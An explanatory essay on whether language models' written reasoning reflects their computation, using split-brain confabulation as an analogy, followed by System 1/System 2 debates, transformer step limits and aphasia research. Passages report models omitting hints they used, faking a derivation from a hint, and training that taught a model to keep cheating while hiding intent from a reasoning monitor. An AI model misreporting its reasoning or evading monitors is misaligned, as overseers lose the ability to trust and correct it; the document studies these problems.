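In 2017 the psychologist Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the usual account of the chicken-claw experiment, which assumes that the cut isolates the hemispheres from each other. They found that split-brain patients could report that something had appeared anywhere in view, and say or point to where it was, using speech or either hand. One patient was better at matching pictures to each other when they appeared on the left, and better at matching them to words when they appeared on the right, but it made no difference which hand he used or whether he spoke. On the usual account, he should have needed his left hand to respond to pictures on the left.

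de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, a review that Pinto wrote together with some of his critics, concluded that perception in these patients is largely divided while control of their responses is largely unified, at least under some conditions. Nerve connections deeper in the brain survive the operation and may carry some information across. Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side. And patients have had years to learn tricks, such as tiny movements of the eyes or face that tell one hemisphere what the other has seen. The review suggests that patients who said they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant that they could not identify or name it.

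It is even less clear whether such a patient has one mind or two. P.S. told the researchers that he wanted to be a draftsman, but when they asked his right hemisphere, his left hand spelled out in Scrabble letters that he wanted to race cars. In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga took such results as evidence that each of his hemispheres was conscious. *Visual integration across fixation* describes another patient, DDC, who was very poor at matching two things shown on opposite sides, yet felt confident about his answers. He could combine information from both sides when he had to work deliberately, one step at a time. De Haan and colleagues think the evidence cannot yet settle the question.

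The chicken-shed story does not depend on whether split-brain patients have two completely separate minds. Someone can notice a flash on the left without knowing that it was a picture of snow, and the patient needed to know that to explain the shovel correctly. But an argument about AI that assumes split-brain patients have two completely separate minds relies on a claim that neuroscientists still dispute.

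### From patients to models

The comparison with a language model works like this.

| | Split-brain patient (source) | Language model (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause | A snow scene that only the right hemisphere saw | A hint in the prompt, or a shortcut inside the network |
| Action | The left hand picks the shovel | The model gives an answer |
| Explanation | The shovel is for the chicken shed | Reasons that leave out the hint or the shortcut |
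| How observers know the cause | The experimenters chose the pictures | Researchers planted the hint or traced the computation |
| Link from cause to explanation | Surgeons cut the main one | Nobody has cut it |

In *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, Šekrst (2026) describes a model that follows a hint and then writes out a tidy derivation that never mentions it. She calls this structurally analogous to a split-brain patient whose right hemisphere acts while the left one narrates. In an appendix to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a looser comparison, which they call "a speculative analogy". They point out that brains and transformers both do many things in parallel, while a story tells one thing after another.

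Šekrst's version is more useful because it could turn out to be false. Any description in sentences has to put parallel events in order, even an engineer's accurate account of how a power station works. The patient's story is remarkable because it names the wrong cause, so a good test has to detect when a model does the same.

### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the computation inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable stand-in for parts of the network and used it to chart which internal features contributed to an answer. Then they changed those features in the original model. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, a "Texas" feature became active before the model wrote "Austin". When they replaced it with a "California" feature, the model wrote "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld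 consider this kind of intervention the best available check, because if the explanation were wrong, the predicted change would not have appeared. They add that the features belong to the stand-in and may not match the original exactly.

The team also traced how the model added 36 and 59. It used several paths at once. One path estimated the sum, with features such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. Another worked out the last digit, which must be 5 because 6 + 9 is 15. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the one and then adding the tens.

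This is probably the closest match to the split-brain patient's explanation about the chicken shed. In both cases the explanation came after the event, sounded reasonable and was mostly what an outsider would have guessed. The model's explanation probably didn't fit its method because nothing in training required it to. The model learned to add in whatever way helped it predict text, and separately learned to explain addition from people who do carry the one.

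In another of the team's examples, the model wrote out its reasoning before its answer. The team gave it a hard trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model could not work out the cosine, so it reasoned backwards from the hint. It divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, wrote 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine, and arrived at 4.

### How often models mention a hint

Tracing takes a lot of work for each prompt, so most studies use a simpler test. Researchers ask a question twice, once with a hint and once without. If the hint changes the answer, they know the model used it, and they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. In an early version from 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern to a wrong answer, which lowered accuracy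 by as much as 36%, and they justified the answer in detail without mentioning the pattern.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on reasoning models. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Šekrst gives a lower figure for the same experiments, well under 20%. A 2025 study by James Chua and Owain Evans reported 59% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacked the same training in reasoning. Rates therefore vary widely with the kind of hint and the way researchers count, and none of these figures should be applied to the models of late 2026.

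The test has other limits. Zaman and Srivastava, whom Barez and colleagues cite, argue that it can exaggerate the problem, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A student who glances at a neighbour's answer and then works through the problem properly may show real working without mentioning the glance. A high rate of mentioning hints would not prove much either, since a model might mention every hint and still omit other things that affected its answer.

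### Reasoning that the answer depends on

The patient's story about the shed could not have affected his choice, because he had already pointed to the shovel. A model's written reasoning comes before its answer and is input for every later token, so it can affect the answer. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic stopped a model partway through its reasoning, cut some of the reasoning or inserted a mistake, and let the model continue from the altered text. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article from the Canadian AI institute Amii, summarises the results. On difficult tests, the changes caused large drops in accuracy, and a mistake did the most damage when it came early. On easy tests, accuracy hardly changed even when the researchers removed all of the reasoning. The model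 evidently needed the written steps only for hard problems.

Later work supports this division. Using a 2025 method that removes the information in a single reasoning step from the model's weights, Martin Tutek and colleagues found that the answer depends on some steps but not others. Šekrst also cites a 2026 study in which the answer depended more on the written reasoning when the problem took more computation, and when developers had trained the model specifically to reason. Large models without that training tended not to rely on what they had written.

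These experiments are hard to interpret. If an answer changes after an edit, the deleted step may have mattered, or the altered text may have been so unlike the model's own writing that the model behaved erratically. If the answer stays the same, the model may have another way of reaching it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that writes that a triangle's longest side is 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the error. Some of the benefit of written reasoning may also not depend on its content, since models trained to produce rows of dots before answering have solved problems they otherwise failed. Still, the results on hard problems show that written reasoning is often more than an explanation produced after the fact.

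In the 1980s, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon drew a distinction that fits models better than the split-brain comparison does. People thinking aloud during a task report what they are attending to, whereas people explaining a decision have to infer its causes. Šekrst and Geld cite a review of 94 studies in which thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on accuracy, but asking people to explain themselves changed their performance. A model's written reasoning on a hard problem resembles thinking aloud, except that it raises the model's accuracy. Its later account of how it added two numbers is an explanation, so it deserves less trust.

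### What the model could have said

The most important difference between the patient and a model, shown in the last row of the table, is that the model may have had information about the cause it leaves out. The patient's speaking hemisphere never received the picture of the snow, so he could not have given the right reason however honest he was. A hint in a prompt is part of the text that the model processes for every token it writes. Some traces of the model's internal steps may be available too, because attention lets later tokens draw on vectors that the network computed for earlier ones.

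There are several reasons why a model's explanation could leave out information that affected its answer. The part of the computation that produces the explanation may not have used the information. People seldom write "I saw the answer in the question" in their solutions, so a model that imitates them will seldom write it either. Or training may have rewarded the omission. The split-brain experiments illustrate only the first reason, a lack of access, which least suggests deception.

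Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2025 that training can cause such omissions. They used a second model to check a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating, and penalised the first model when the check found any. After too much of this training, the first model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer showed that it intended to. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the problem was mostly solved. Tomek Korbak and colleagues, whom Šekrst cites, warn that developers take the same risk whenever they train the reasoning directly, even if they only want it shorter or tidier. Rewarding a model for final answers that people like may also change its reasoning, because many of the same weights produce both.

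### Whether models can observe themselves

If models had reliable access to their internal states, developers could perhaps train them to report those states accurately. In 2025, Lindsey tested for such access. He found the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In a later replication, Hahami, Jain and Sinha also found a 20% success rate with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Its performance fell sharply when they changed the question, for instance to a multiple-choice format. But it could identify how strongly they had added the concept with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

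Felix Binder and colleagues found that models predicted their own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than stronger models predicted it, even when the stronger models had trained on the same records of that behaviour. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that an observer lacks.

Šekrst thinks these results fit Gazzaniga's theory of the interpreter, because the models have occasional access to their states and fill the gaps fluently. She notes that models sometimes confidently report concepts that nobody planted, and that nobody can tell a real report from an invented one through conversation alone. Her description of the models seems right. But the chicken-claw experiment was so striking because it involved a complete lack of access, so the healthy people who defended the wrong face are a closer match for models with limited access.

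Anthropic has also tried using a separate program to report on a model's internal activity. Its "natural language autoencoders", published in 2026, use one copy of a model to turn a vector from inside the network into a short English description, and another copy to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow the vector to be rebuilt accurately. The rebuilt vectors captured about 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

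Šekrst and Geld use the chicken-claw experiment to argue that a description can identify a state without explaining it. For example, a description might say that a state responds to words such as "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about "sorry" may be enough to rebuild the vector, so the part about softening bad news could be false without making the reconstruction worse. Anthropic's researchers recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that this is hardest to do for hidden goals and deception, which safety researchers most want to find. An auditor can check the method on a model with a goal that researchers planted, but an ordinary model has no known goal to compare the descriptions with.

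### Using written reasoning as evidence

Developers and safety researchers read written reasoning, or have another model read it, to catch a model that is cheating or planning something harmful. A written plan to cheat is good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that the model isn't cheating, as a rough calculation based on the hint experiments shows. Suppose a model uses a hint in 100 of 200 answers, mentions it in 25 of those 100, and never mentions a hint it did not use. The model then used the hint in 75 of the 175 answers that don't mention it, or 43%. Finding no mention lowers the probability that the model used the hint only from 50% to 43%. If the model mentioned the hint in 59% of the answers where it used it, the probability would fall to 29%.

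Monitoring may work better than this in practice. A model can follow a hint without writing anything about it, but a harmful plan with many steps may be too hard to carry out without written reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that when a task required written reasoning, models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor. This protection depends on how much a model can do without writing, so developers have to measure that ability again for each new model. The protection would also disappear if developers adopted designs that reason entirely in internal vectors.

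Many researchers rely too heavily on models' written reasoning. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers about such reasoning from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, a method or safety argument depended on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The overall share may be too high, because a person who classified 100 of the papers by hand was often more lenient than GPT-4o.

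Barez and colleagues defend this standard against the objection that people also invent reasons and we trust them anyway. They argue that in important matters we check people's explanations against documents and other evidence, and that people do not normally go through training that could teach them to omit their real reasons. Researchers can also examine and alter a model's internal activity in ways that would be unethical with a person. Barez and colleagues recommend that anyone who offers written reasoning as an explanation should test whether the answer depended on it, and publish the result.

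Šekrst draws a different conclusion from the analogy. Some philosophers hold that conscious experience partly consists of a story the brain tells about itself without full access to its own workings. If they are right, training a model to report its computation accurately would remove a feature they would look for in a conscious machine. She asks developers to record how they have trained a model's reasoning, so that anyone who later studies the model for signs of consciousness knows what that training may have changed. She does not claim that models are conscious or that developers should leave the reasoning unreliable.

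## System 1 and System 2

The experiments on altered reasoning showed that the steps a model writes down can help it solve hard problems. Those steps also matter for one of the most popular comparisons between models and minds, in which a language model has fast, automatic thinking (which psychologists call System 1) but not slow, effortful thinking (System 2). Several leading AI researchers put neural networks under System 1, and some concluded that reasoning would need a very different kind of machine.

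### Two kinds of thinking

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized the terms System 1 and System 2 in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In a 2020 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, he explained them with two arithmetic problems. System 1 produces the answer to 2 + 2 automatically. For 27 × 14, only a procedure comes to mind, and System 2 has to carry it out, which takes effort, occupies short-term memory and leaves no room for other work.

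In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people answer ten, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. In Kahneman's account, System 1 suggests ten cents, and people get the puzzle wrong because they don't make the effort to check that answer.

Kahneman did not think the two systems were separate parts of the brain. In the book he called them fictitious characters and said that neither is located in any one part of the brain. In the interview he said that "system" is a misleading but useful word, and that System 1 is easier to think of as a family of activities. Nobody could find System 2 by dissecting a brain, so failing to find it in a network's design is only weak evidence that the network lacks it.

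Güss and Powell (2026) count the theory among the most influential in cognitive psychology, but some psychologists want to abandon it. In 2018 David Melnikoff and John Bargh objected that it groups features that often don't occur together. People describe System 1 as unintentional, uncontrollable, unconscious and efficient, and System 2 as the opposite of each. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* quotes their discussion of the bat-and-ball problem. The ten-cent answer is uncontrollable, because no experimenter has found a way to make people think of a different number first. But it is also intentional, because it occurs only to someone who is trying to solve the problem.

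In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) had already replied to earlier critics that there is no single generic dual-process theory to attack. They define slow thinking more narrowly, as thinking that relies heavily on working memory and lets people reason about hypothetical situations. Features such as speed often accompany it but don't define it. This definition answers much of Melnikoff and Bargh's objection, and it gives a more useful question about a machine, which is whether it can hold intermediate results and work on them.

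De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, questions a different assumption, that only slow thinking can produce the logical answer. He and Bence Bago asked people to answer reasoning problems twice, first immediately and then after as much thought as they liked. In one problem, participants judged whether a strong member of a group of 995 IT technicians and 5 boxers was more likely to be a technician or a boxer. The stereotype suggests a boxer, but the numbers favour a technician. Some participants had only three seconds to give their first answer while remembering a pattern of dots on a grid, which left them little capacity for deliberation.

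According to Jarrett's (2016) summary in *Contra Kahneman, your mind's fast and intuitive "System One" is capable of logic*, people were wrong at first and stayed wrong about half the time, were right immediately about 30% of the time, and corrected a wrong first answer only about 10% of the time. De Neys also cites a large study in which time pressure and similar obstacles lowered accuracy from 62% to 52%, a real but modest drop. He accepts that nobody can completely rule out some very quick deliberation, because the theory doesn't specify how many seconds separate intuition from thought.

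He also argues that the usual theory has trouble explaining how people know when to stop and think. If only System 2 can work out the logical answer, people cannot tell that their intuition conflicts with it until System 2 has already worked it out. Developers of language models face a practical version of this problem when they decide which questions a model should answer with long written reasoning.

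### How AI researchers used the labels

In December 2019 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a talk at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, titled *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019). He placed current deep learning in System 1, which he described as intuitive, fast, unconscious, "non-linguistic" and habitual. He placed future deep learning in System 2, which he described as slow, logical, sequential, conscious and linguistic, and which covered planning and reasoning.

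On that list, a machine that writes essays already has one feature of System 2. Kahneman agreed in the 2020 interview that deep learning was "more like a system one product", because it matched patterns and couldn't reason or represent causes. But he also said that System 1 "has language" and produces our speech, since people don't deliberately choose every word. The two men gave deep learning the same label but disagreed about which system language belongs to, which is the kind of confusion Melnikoff and Bargh complained about.

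In the abstract of his talk, Bengio expected deep learning to handle System 2 tasks through "novel deep architectures and training frameworks", and he named attention and reinforcement learning among the tools making this possible. He was right about both tools, which today's reasoning models use. He was less accurate about new architectures, because these models are built on the transformer, which was already two years old when he gave the talk.

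In March 2024, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, pointed out that a language model uses the same amount of computation for every token (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). The computation behind an answer therefore depends on the answer's length and not on whether the question is easy, hard or impossible, whereas people spend longer on harder problems. LeCun compared this difference to the one between System 1 and System 2, and said that language models "currently cannot do" deliberate planning.

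LeCun predicted that systems able to plan their answers would be "extremely different" from models that write one token after another. He proposed a network that scores how well an answer fits a question. The system would start with an abstract representation of an answer, adjust it repeatedly to improve the score, and only then turn it into words.

LeCun's view seems to have hardened over time. In the 2020 interview, Fridman told Kahneman that LeCun expected pattern matching to start to look like System 2 without a major change in architecture. This account is second-hand, and "architecture" may have meant neural networks in general.

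Popular versions go further than LeCun did. In *Thinking Fast Without the Slow*, a post on a website for programmers, Bakken quotes him, insists that "This isn't just an analogy" and calls a language model "entirely basal ganglia", referring to a deep brain region involved in habits. Language models do a fixed amount of computation per token, but this implies nothing about the basal ganglia.

### Counting the steps

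LeCun's point about computation doesn't depend on psychology. Each layer of a transformer works on vectors from the layer below. If each layer counts as one step, a model with *L* layers can take at most *L* sequential steps before it produces a token. A longer prompt gives each layer more vectors to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe this as parallel computation of fixed depth.

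By writing, a model can take more steps in sequence than it has layers. Each new token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom, where the next run can build on it. After *n* tokens, a model with *L* layers can complete a chain of about *n* × *L* steps. A model with 80 layers gets 80 steps if it answers in one token, and about 80,000 if it first writes 1,000 tokens. Only the token goes back to the bottom layer, so the model has to write down whatever the longer chain depends on.

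Suppose someone asks whether a string of 1s and 0s contains an odd number of 1s. The simplest method is to start at "even", read from left to right, and switch the answer at each 1. For 1011, the running answers are odd, odd, even and odd. A string of 1,000 digits takes 1,000 such steps, too many for a model with 80 layers to do in one forward pass. But if the model writes down the running answer after each digit, it needs only one small update per token.

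This example, called parity, shows well how writing helps, but a network can take a shortcut by adding up all the ones at once and checking whether the total is odd. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that one layer is enough for this in practice, so a model that fails at parity doesn't necessarily have too few layers.

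For a stricter test, Li and colleagues used problems that probably have no such shortcut. One of them is to square a number, divide by a fixed number, keep the remainder and repeat. Starting from 3 and dividing by 77 gives the remainders 9, 4, 16 and 25. With large enough numbers, nobody knows a general way to find the thousandth remainder without working through the earlier ones. Transformers that had to answer at once needed a great many layers or couldn't solve the problems at all, while those that wrote intermediate steps needed only a few layers.

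Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* logic gates can solve, if it writes *T* intermediate tokens and its vectors get slightly longer as the input grows. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the model gains little if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. It can do much more if the number grows in proportion to the length, including any task that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do by reading the input once, as in the parity example.

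These theorems are about what a transformer could do with the right weights, which training may not find. They also concern inputs that keep getting longer while the number of layers stays the same, so they set no exact limit for any particular model. For example, Li and colleagues count a long series of shuffles of five objects as a serial problem, but one can combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A series of 1,000 shuffles takes ten rounds, which fits easily within 80 layers.

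LeCun was right that some problems need more serial steps than a model can take before writing a single token. But he also granted that total computation grows with the number of tokens, which weakens his conclusion. A model that writes more when a question is harder uses more computation on it, as a person would, with the same architecture. The extra steps don't have to be words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses transformers that run their vectors through the same layers several times before they write anything. This design change is much smaller than the one LeCun had in mind.

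### Trick questions

Psychologists already had tests of System 1 and System 2, and researchers soon gave them to language models. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022), later extended to GPT-4, tested ten generations of OpenAI's models and about 450 people on 150 new puzzles like the one about the bat and ball. In one puzzle, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the task is to say when the cave was half full. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the right answer is 59. The table gives the percentage of answers that were right and the percentage that were the tempting wrong answer.

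| | Right | Fell for the trick |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 55 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5 | 80 |
| The same model, told to use algebra | 28 | 29 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-4, told not to explain | 88 | 10 |

The oldest and smallest models rarely gave the intuitive but wrong answers, because they didn't understand the questions well enough. GPT-3 gave them more often than people did. Hagendorff and colleagues concluded that these answers could only come from something like System 1, since the models couldn't deliberate internally. When the researchers told GPT-3 to use algebra, it wrote out its steps every time and did better, though many of its attempts contained other mistakes.

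The last row of the table doesn't fit the comparison well, because ChatGPT-4 solved 88% of the puzzles without any written steps, more than twice the share that people solved. Hagendorff and colleagues call this a well-developed intuition, and it resembles De Neys's finding that people who get such problems right often do so at once. But ChatGPT-4 may simply have seen many similar puzzles in training. GPT-3 improved when its prompt included solved examples, going from no correct answers on the bat-and-ball type to about 78% after 30 examples.

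Familiarity is less likely to explain the results on 50 questions with a false assumption built in, such as where whales have their gills, because these questions varied much more than the puzzles. ChatGPT-4 pointed out the error in 88% of them without writing out any reasoning first, while people noticed it in 26%.

The limit on serial steps gave no reason to expect models to fail these tests. The bat-and-ball puzzle takes two operations, subtracting the price difference from the total and halving the result, or (1.10 − 1.00) ÷ 2, and GPT-3 had 96 layers. Its mistakes came from what it had learned, and later training corrected them. Only long calculations run into the limit, though people who had labelled the models System 1 might have expected them to fail on trick questions as well.

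### Training a model to be fast or slow

If fast and slow answers are two styles, developers can train a model to favour either. For *Reasoning on a Spectrum* (2025), Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues prepared 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive answer and a step-by-step one. GPT-4o wrote most of them from examples by cognitive scientists, who checked the results and revised about a fifth. Both kinds of answer averaged a little over 80 tokens, so that the models wouldn't simply learn to give longer or shorter answers. The team then trained versions of two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to prefer one kind or the other.

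On one set of arithmetic problems, Llama scored 90.7% before this training, 94.4% after training towards slow answers and 77.2% after training towards fast ones. On a set of common-sense questions, it scored 67.6% before training, 60.9% after the slow-answer training and 68.2% after the fast-answer training. The gap between the two styles on these questions came mostly from the slow style lowering the score, since the fast style raised it by only 0.6 points. Across all the common-sense tests, the fast style never raised Llama's score by more than 2.4 points.

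When Ziabari and colleagues mixed the two kinds of training answers in different proportions, accuracy changed steadily from one extreme to the other. This looks like a range of styles, with no sign of a separate System 2 that switches on. They also built a system that chose between a fast model's answer and a slow model's answer according to how uncertain each model was. It did better than either model on nearly all the tests, but it had to produce both answers before choosing. This resembles a theory De Neys criticises, in which people always think in both ways at once and so never save any effort.

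A study of 15 open models, Yang, Gao and Wu (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, measured what deliberation adds and what it costs. They asked for an immediate answer to multiple-choice questions and for a second answer after written reasoning. The change in accuracy is

gain = (share of wrong answers corrected × wrong answers) − (share of right answers spoiled × right answers)

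The smallest Qwen model got 53.9% right before reasoning. Reasoning corrected 29.9% of its wrong answers but made 32.8% of its right ones wrong, so it gained 13.8 points and lost 17.7, a net drop of 3.9. A Qwen model about twenty times larger started at 79.5%. Reasoning corrected slightly more of its wrong answers (33.9%) but made only 6.8% of its right ones wrong, and its score rose by 1.5 points. QwQ, a model of the same size trained specifically for reasoning, gained 7.9 points.

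The subject mattered even more than model size. Averaged over the 15 models, written reasoning raised scores by 19 points in mathematics and lowered them by 3 in political science. Yang and colleagues suggest that reasoning can't supply missing facts and gives a model more chances to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. All of these models are old by late-2026 standards, so the exact figures won't apply to current ones. The results are still evidence against the assumption that adding a slow mode to a fast model is enough to make it reliable.

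### Apple's puzzles

By 2025 developers were selling reasoning models that wrote at length. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June of that year, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four kinds of puzzle whose size they could vary. They reported that the reasoning models failed completely once the puzzles became large enough.

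One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy versions. The reasoning models were ahead on medium ones, and both scored close to zero on the largest. As the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle hardly helped. Many readers took this as proof that the models only imitated reasoning.

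Alex Lawsen replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He pointed out that the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution, because the boat was too small for the number of passengers. He also argued that listing every move of a large Tower of Hanoi takes more text than a model is allowed to write. When he asked for a short program to print the moves instead, models could write one for a tower of 15 discs.

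The objection about the river crossing is decisive for those puzzles, but the one about length explains only some of the failures. A tower of *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At about ten tokens a move, 15 discs need about 330,000 tokens, far above the study's limit of 64,000. But models also failed with ten discs, which take 1,023 moves and about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit.

A small error rate could explain much of this. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of completing 1,023 moves without a mistake is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. At 99% per move, the chance is about 0.003%. A score that counts only perfect solutions can be very low even when the model follows the right method almost all the time. A small error rate doesn't explain why the models wrote less, which may result from training.

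Apple's study showed that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures, which is a weakness in anything people want to trust with long tasks. But the models had enough serial steps available, so their failures are not evidence for LeCun's limit. Most people would also lose their place somewhere in a thousand moves, and we don't conclude from this that they lack System 2.

### From contest problems to open conjectures

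DeepSeek's published work gives the clearest evidence about architecture. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, uses the same network design as the company's earlier model V3. It differs mainly in its reinforcement learning, which led it to write much longer reasoning and sometimes go back to try another approach. The longer reasoning, and the training in how to use it, raised the share of problems solved on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, from about 39% for V3 to about 80% for R1.

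In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits.

Models then moved on to problems that no human had solved. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a question from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. Two other central conjectures in the same field follow from it. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October, and by the next day it had been written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November 2026. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was probably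 the most famous open problem in mathematics.

A long proof is one of the clearest examples of System 2 work. Each step depends on earlier ones, and a single false step can invalidate the whole proof. A proof checker would reject text that only sounded like mathematics. The prediction that systems built on language models could not do this kind of reasoning was wrong.

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says there is "no search in a pure LLM", and that systems which generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best are no longer pure language models. The distinction is real, since a program that runs a model a thousand times and keeps the best result does more than the model alone. The companies haven't published enough about their 2026 systems to show how much they relied on this kind of search, or whether the networks themselves contain something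 new.

But R1 searches for an answer within one long text that it writes, so it does not need a second network to choose among its answers. And if "pure" excludes every system that succeeds, no success could count against the claim. In 2024 LeCun expected planning systems to work by adjusting abstract representations instead of predicting tokens, but R1, at least, reasons by predicting tokens. LeCun still expects more from other designs. Brown University (2026) reported in April that he wants systems with world models, which predict what will happen after an action, and that he thinks these need a new approach that learns from video and other sensory data as well as text. Success in mathematics doesn't settle whether he is right about planning in the physical world.

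Some researchers still describe language models as System 1. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026) write in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* that language models can be considered "System 1 machines by design" because their architecture is connectionist, meaning a network of simple units. But a brain is also a network of units, so by that reasoning people would be System 1 machines too.

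Their experiment doesn't test the label. They built networks of related words from free associations to represent System 1, and from definitions and categories to represent System 2. In the human data, the three kinds of network had distinct structures, and the System 2 networks contained less gender bias. Neither result held consistently for the two models tested, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. But the definitions and categories in the human data came from WordNet, a reference work that specialists compiled, so the experiment was partly comparing small language models with a dictionary.

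### Work that nobody can check

The sceptics' strongest remaining argument is about how models learn to reason. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun notes that a computer can run a program or check a proof, but a person has to judge the quality of most other outputs. Reinforcement learning in mathematics can therefore score every attempt reliably. A company deciding whether to enter a new market waits years for the result and never learns what would have happened if it had chosen differently. If models learned to deliberate mainly where answers can be checked, their reasoning elsewhere may be much worse than their proofs suggest.

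This is a good reason not to infer sound business or political judgment from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But the tests above don't measure the problem directly. Yang and colleagues' political science questions had correct answers, just as their mathematics questions did, so the models' poor results in political science suggest missing knowledge rather than a lack of checkable answers.

The gap also divides tasks differently than System 1 and System 2 do. Choosing a market and proving a theorem are both slow, deliberate work for a person, but only the proof can be reliably checked. Human experts have similar trouble when feedback is late or unclear. If feedback is the cause, better ways of judging answers should narrow the gap without a new architecture. Models should stay behind even on open-ended tasks with reliable judges if the cause is instead the network's design. One could test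 this by training a model on forecasting questions, some that resolve within days and others only after years, and then comparing its judgment on new questions of both kinds. The model's written reasoning would not settle the matter, because it may not reflect what led to the answer.

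## The argument that language without thought limits language models

LeCun doubted that language models could deliberate, because of how they compute. Other sceptics base their doubts on the training data. They cite neuroscientists' finding that language and reasoning depend on largely different parts of the human brain, and conclude that a machine trained on language will learn language but not reasoning.

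### Thinking without language

Researchers locate the language areas in a person's brain by scanning the person reading sentences and then lists of made-up words such as "blunker". Several connected areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, respond more strongly to the sentences. Together, these areas form the language network. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, report that the language network responds when people listen, read, speak or write, and that it is sensitive to both word meanings and sentence structure. But it responds little when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code. Those tasks activate the multiple demand network, and working out what someone else believes activates the theory of mind network.

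A brain scan shows which areas are active during a task but not which ones the task requires, so researchers also study people with aphasia, who have lost language through brain damage. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men with large lesions in the left hemisphere. One, S.O., had been a university professor with advanced knowledge of mathematics. In one test, the men heard or read a sentence such as "The man killed the lion" and chose between a picture of that event and one with the roles reversed.

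| | Expected from guessing | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken words matched to pictures (of 66) | 16.5 | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| Spoken sentences matched to pictures (of 100) | 50 | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Written sentences matched to pictures (of 100) | 50 | 42 | 43 | 49 |

The men still understood many single words, but they couldn't use grammar to work out who had killed whom. Yet all three could add, subtract, multiply and divide. They could also solve problems that seem to need something like grammar, such as 60 ÷ 12 and 12 ÷ 60, which contain the same numbers in a different order, just as the two sentences about the lion contain the same words. They handled brackets too, as in 12 − (4 + 3), which is 5 but would be 11 without the brackets.

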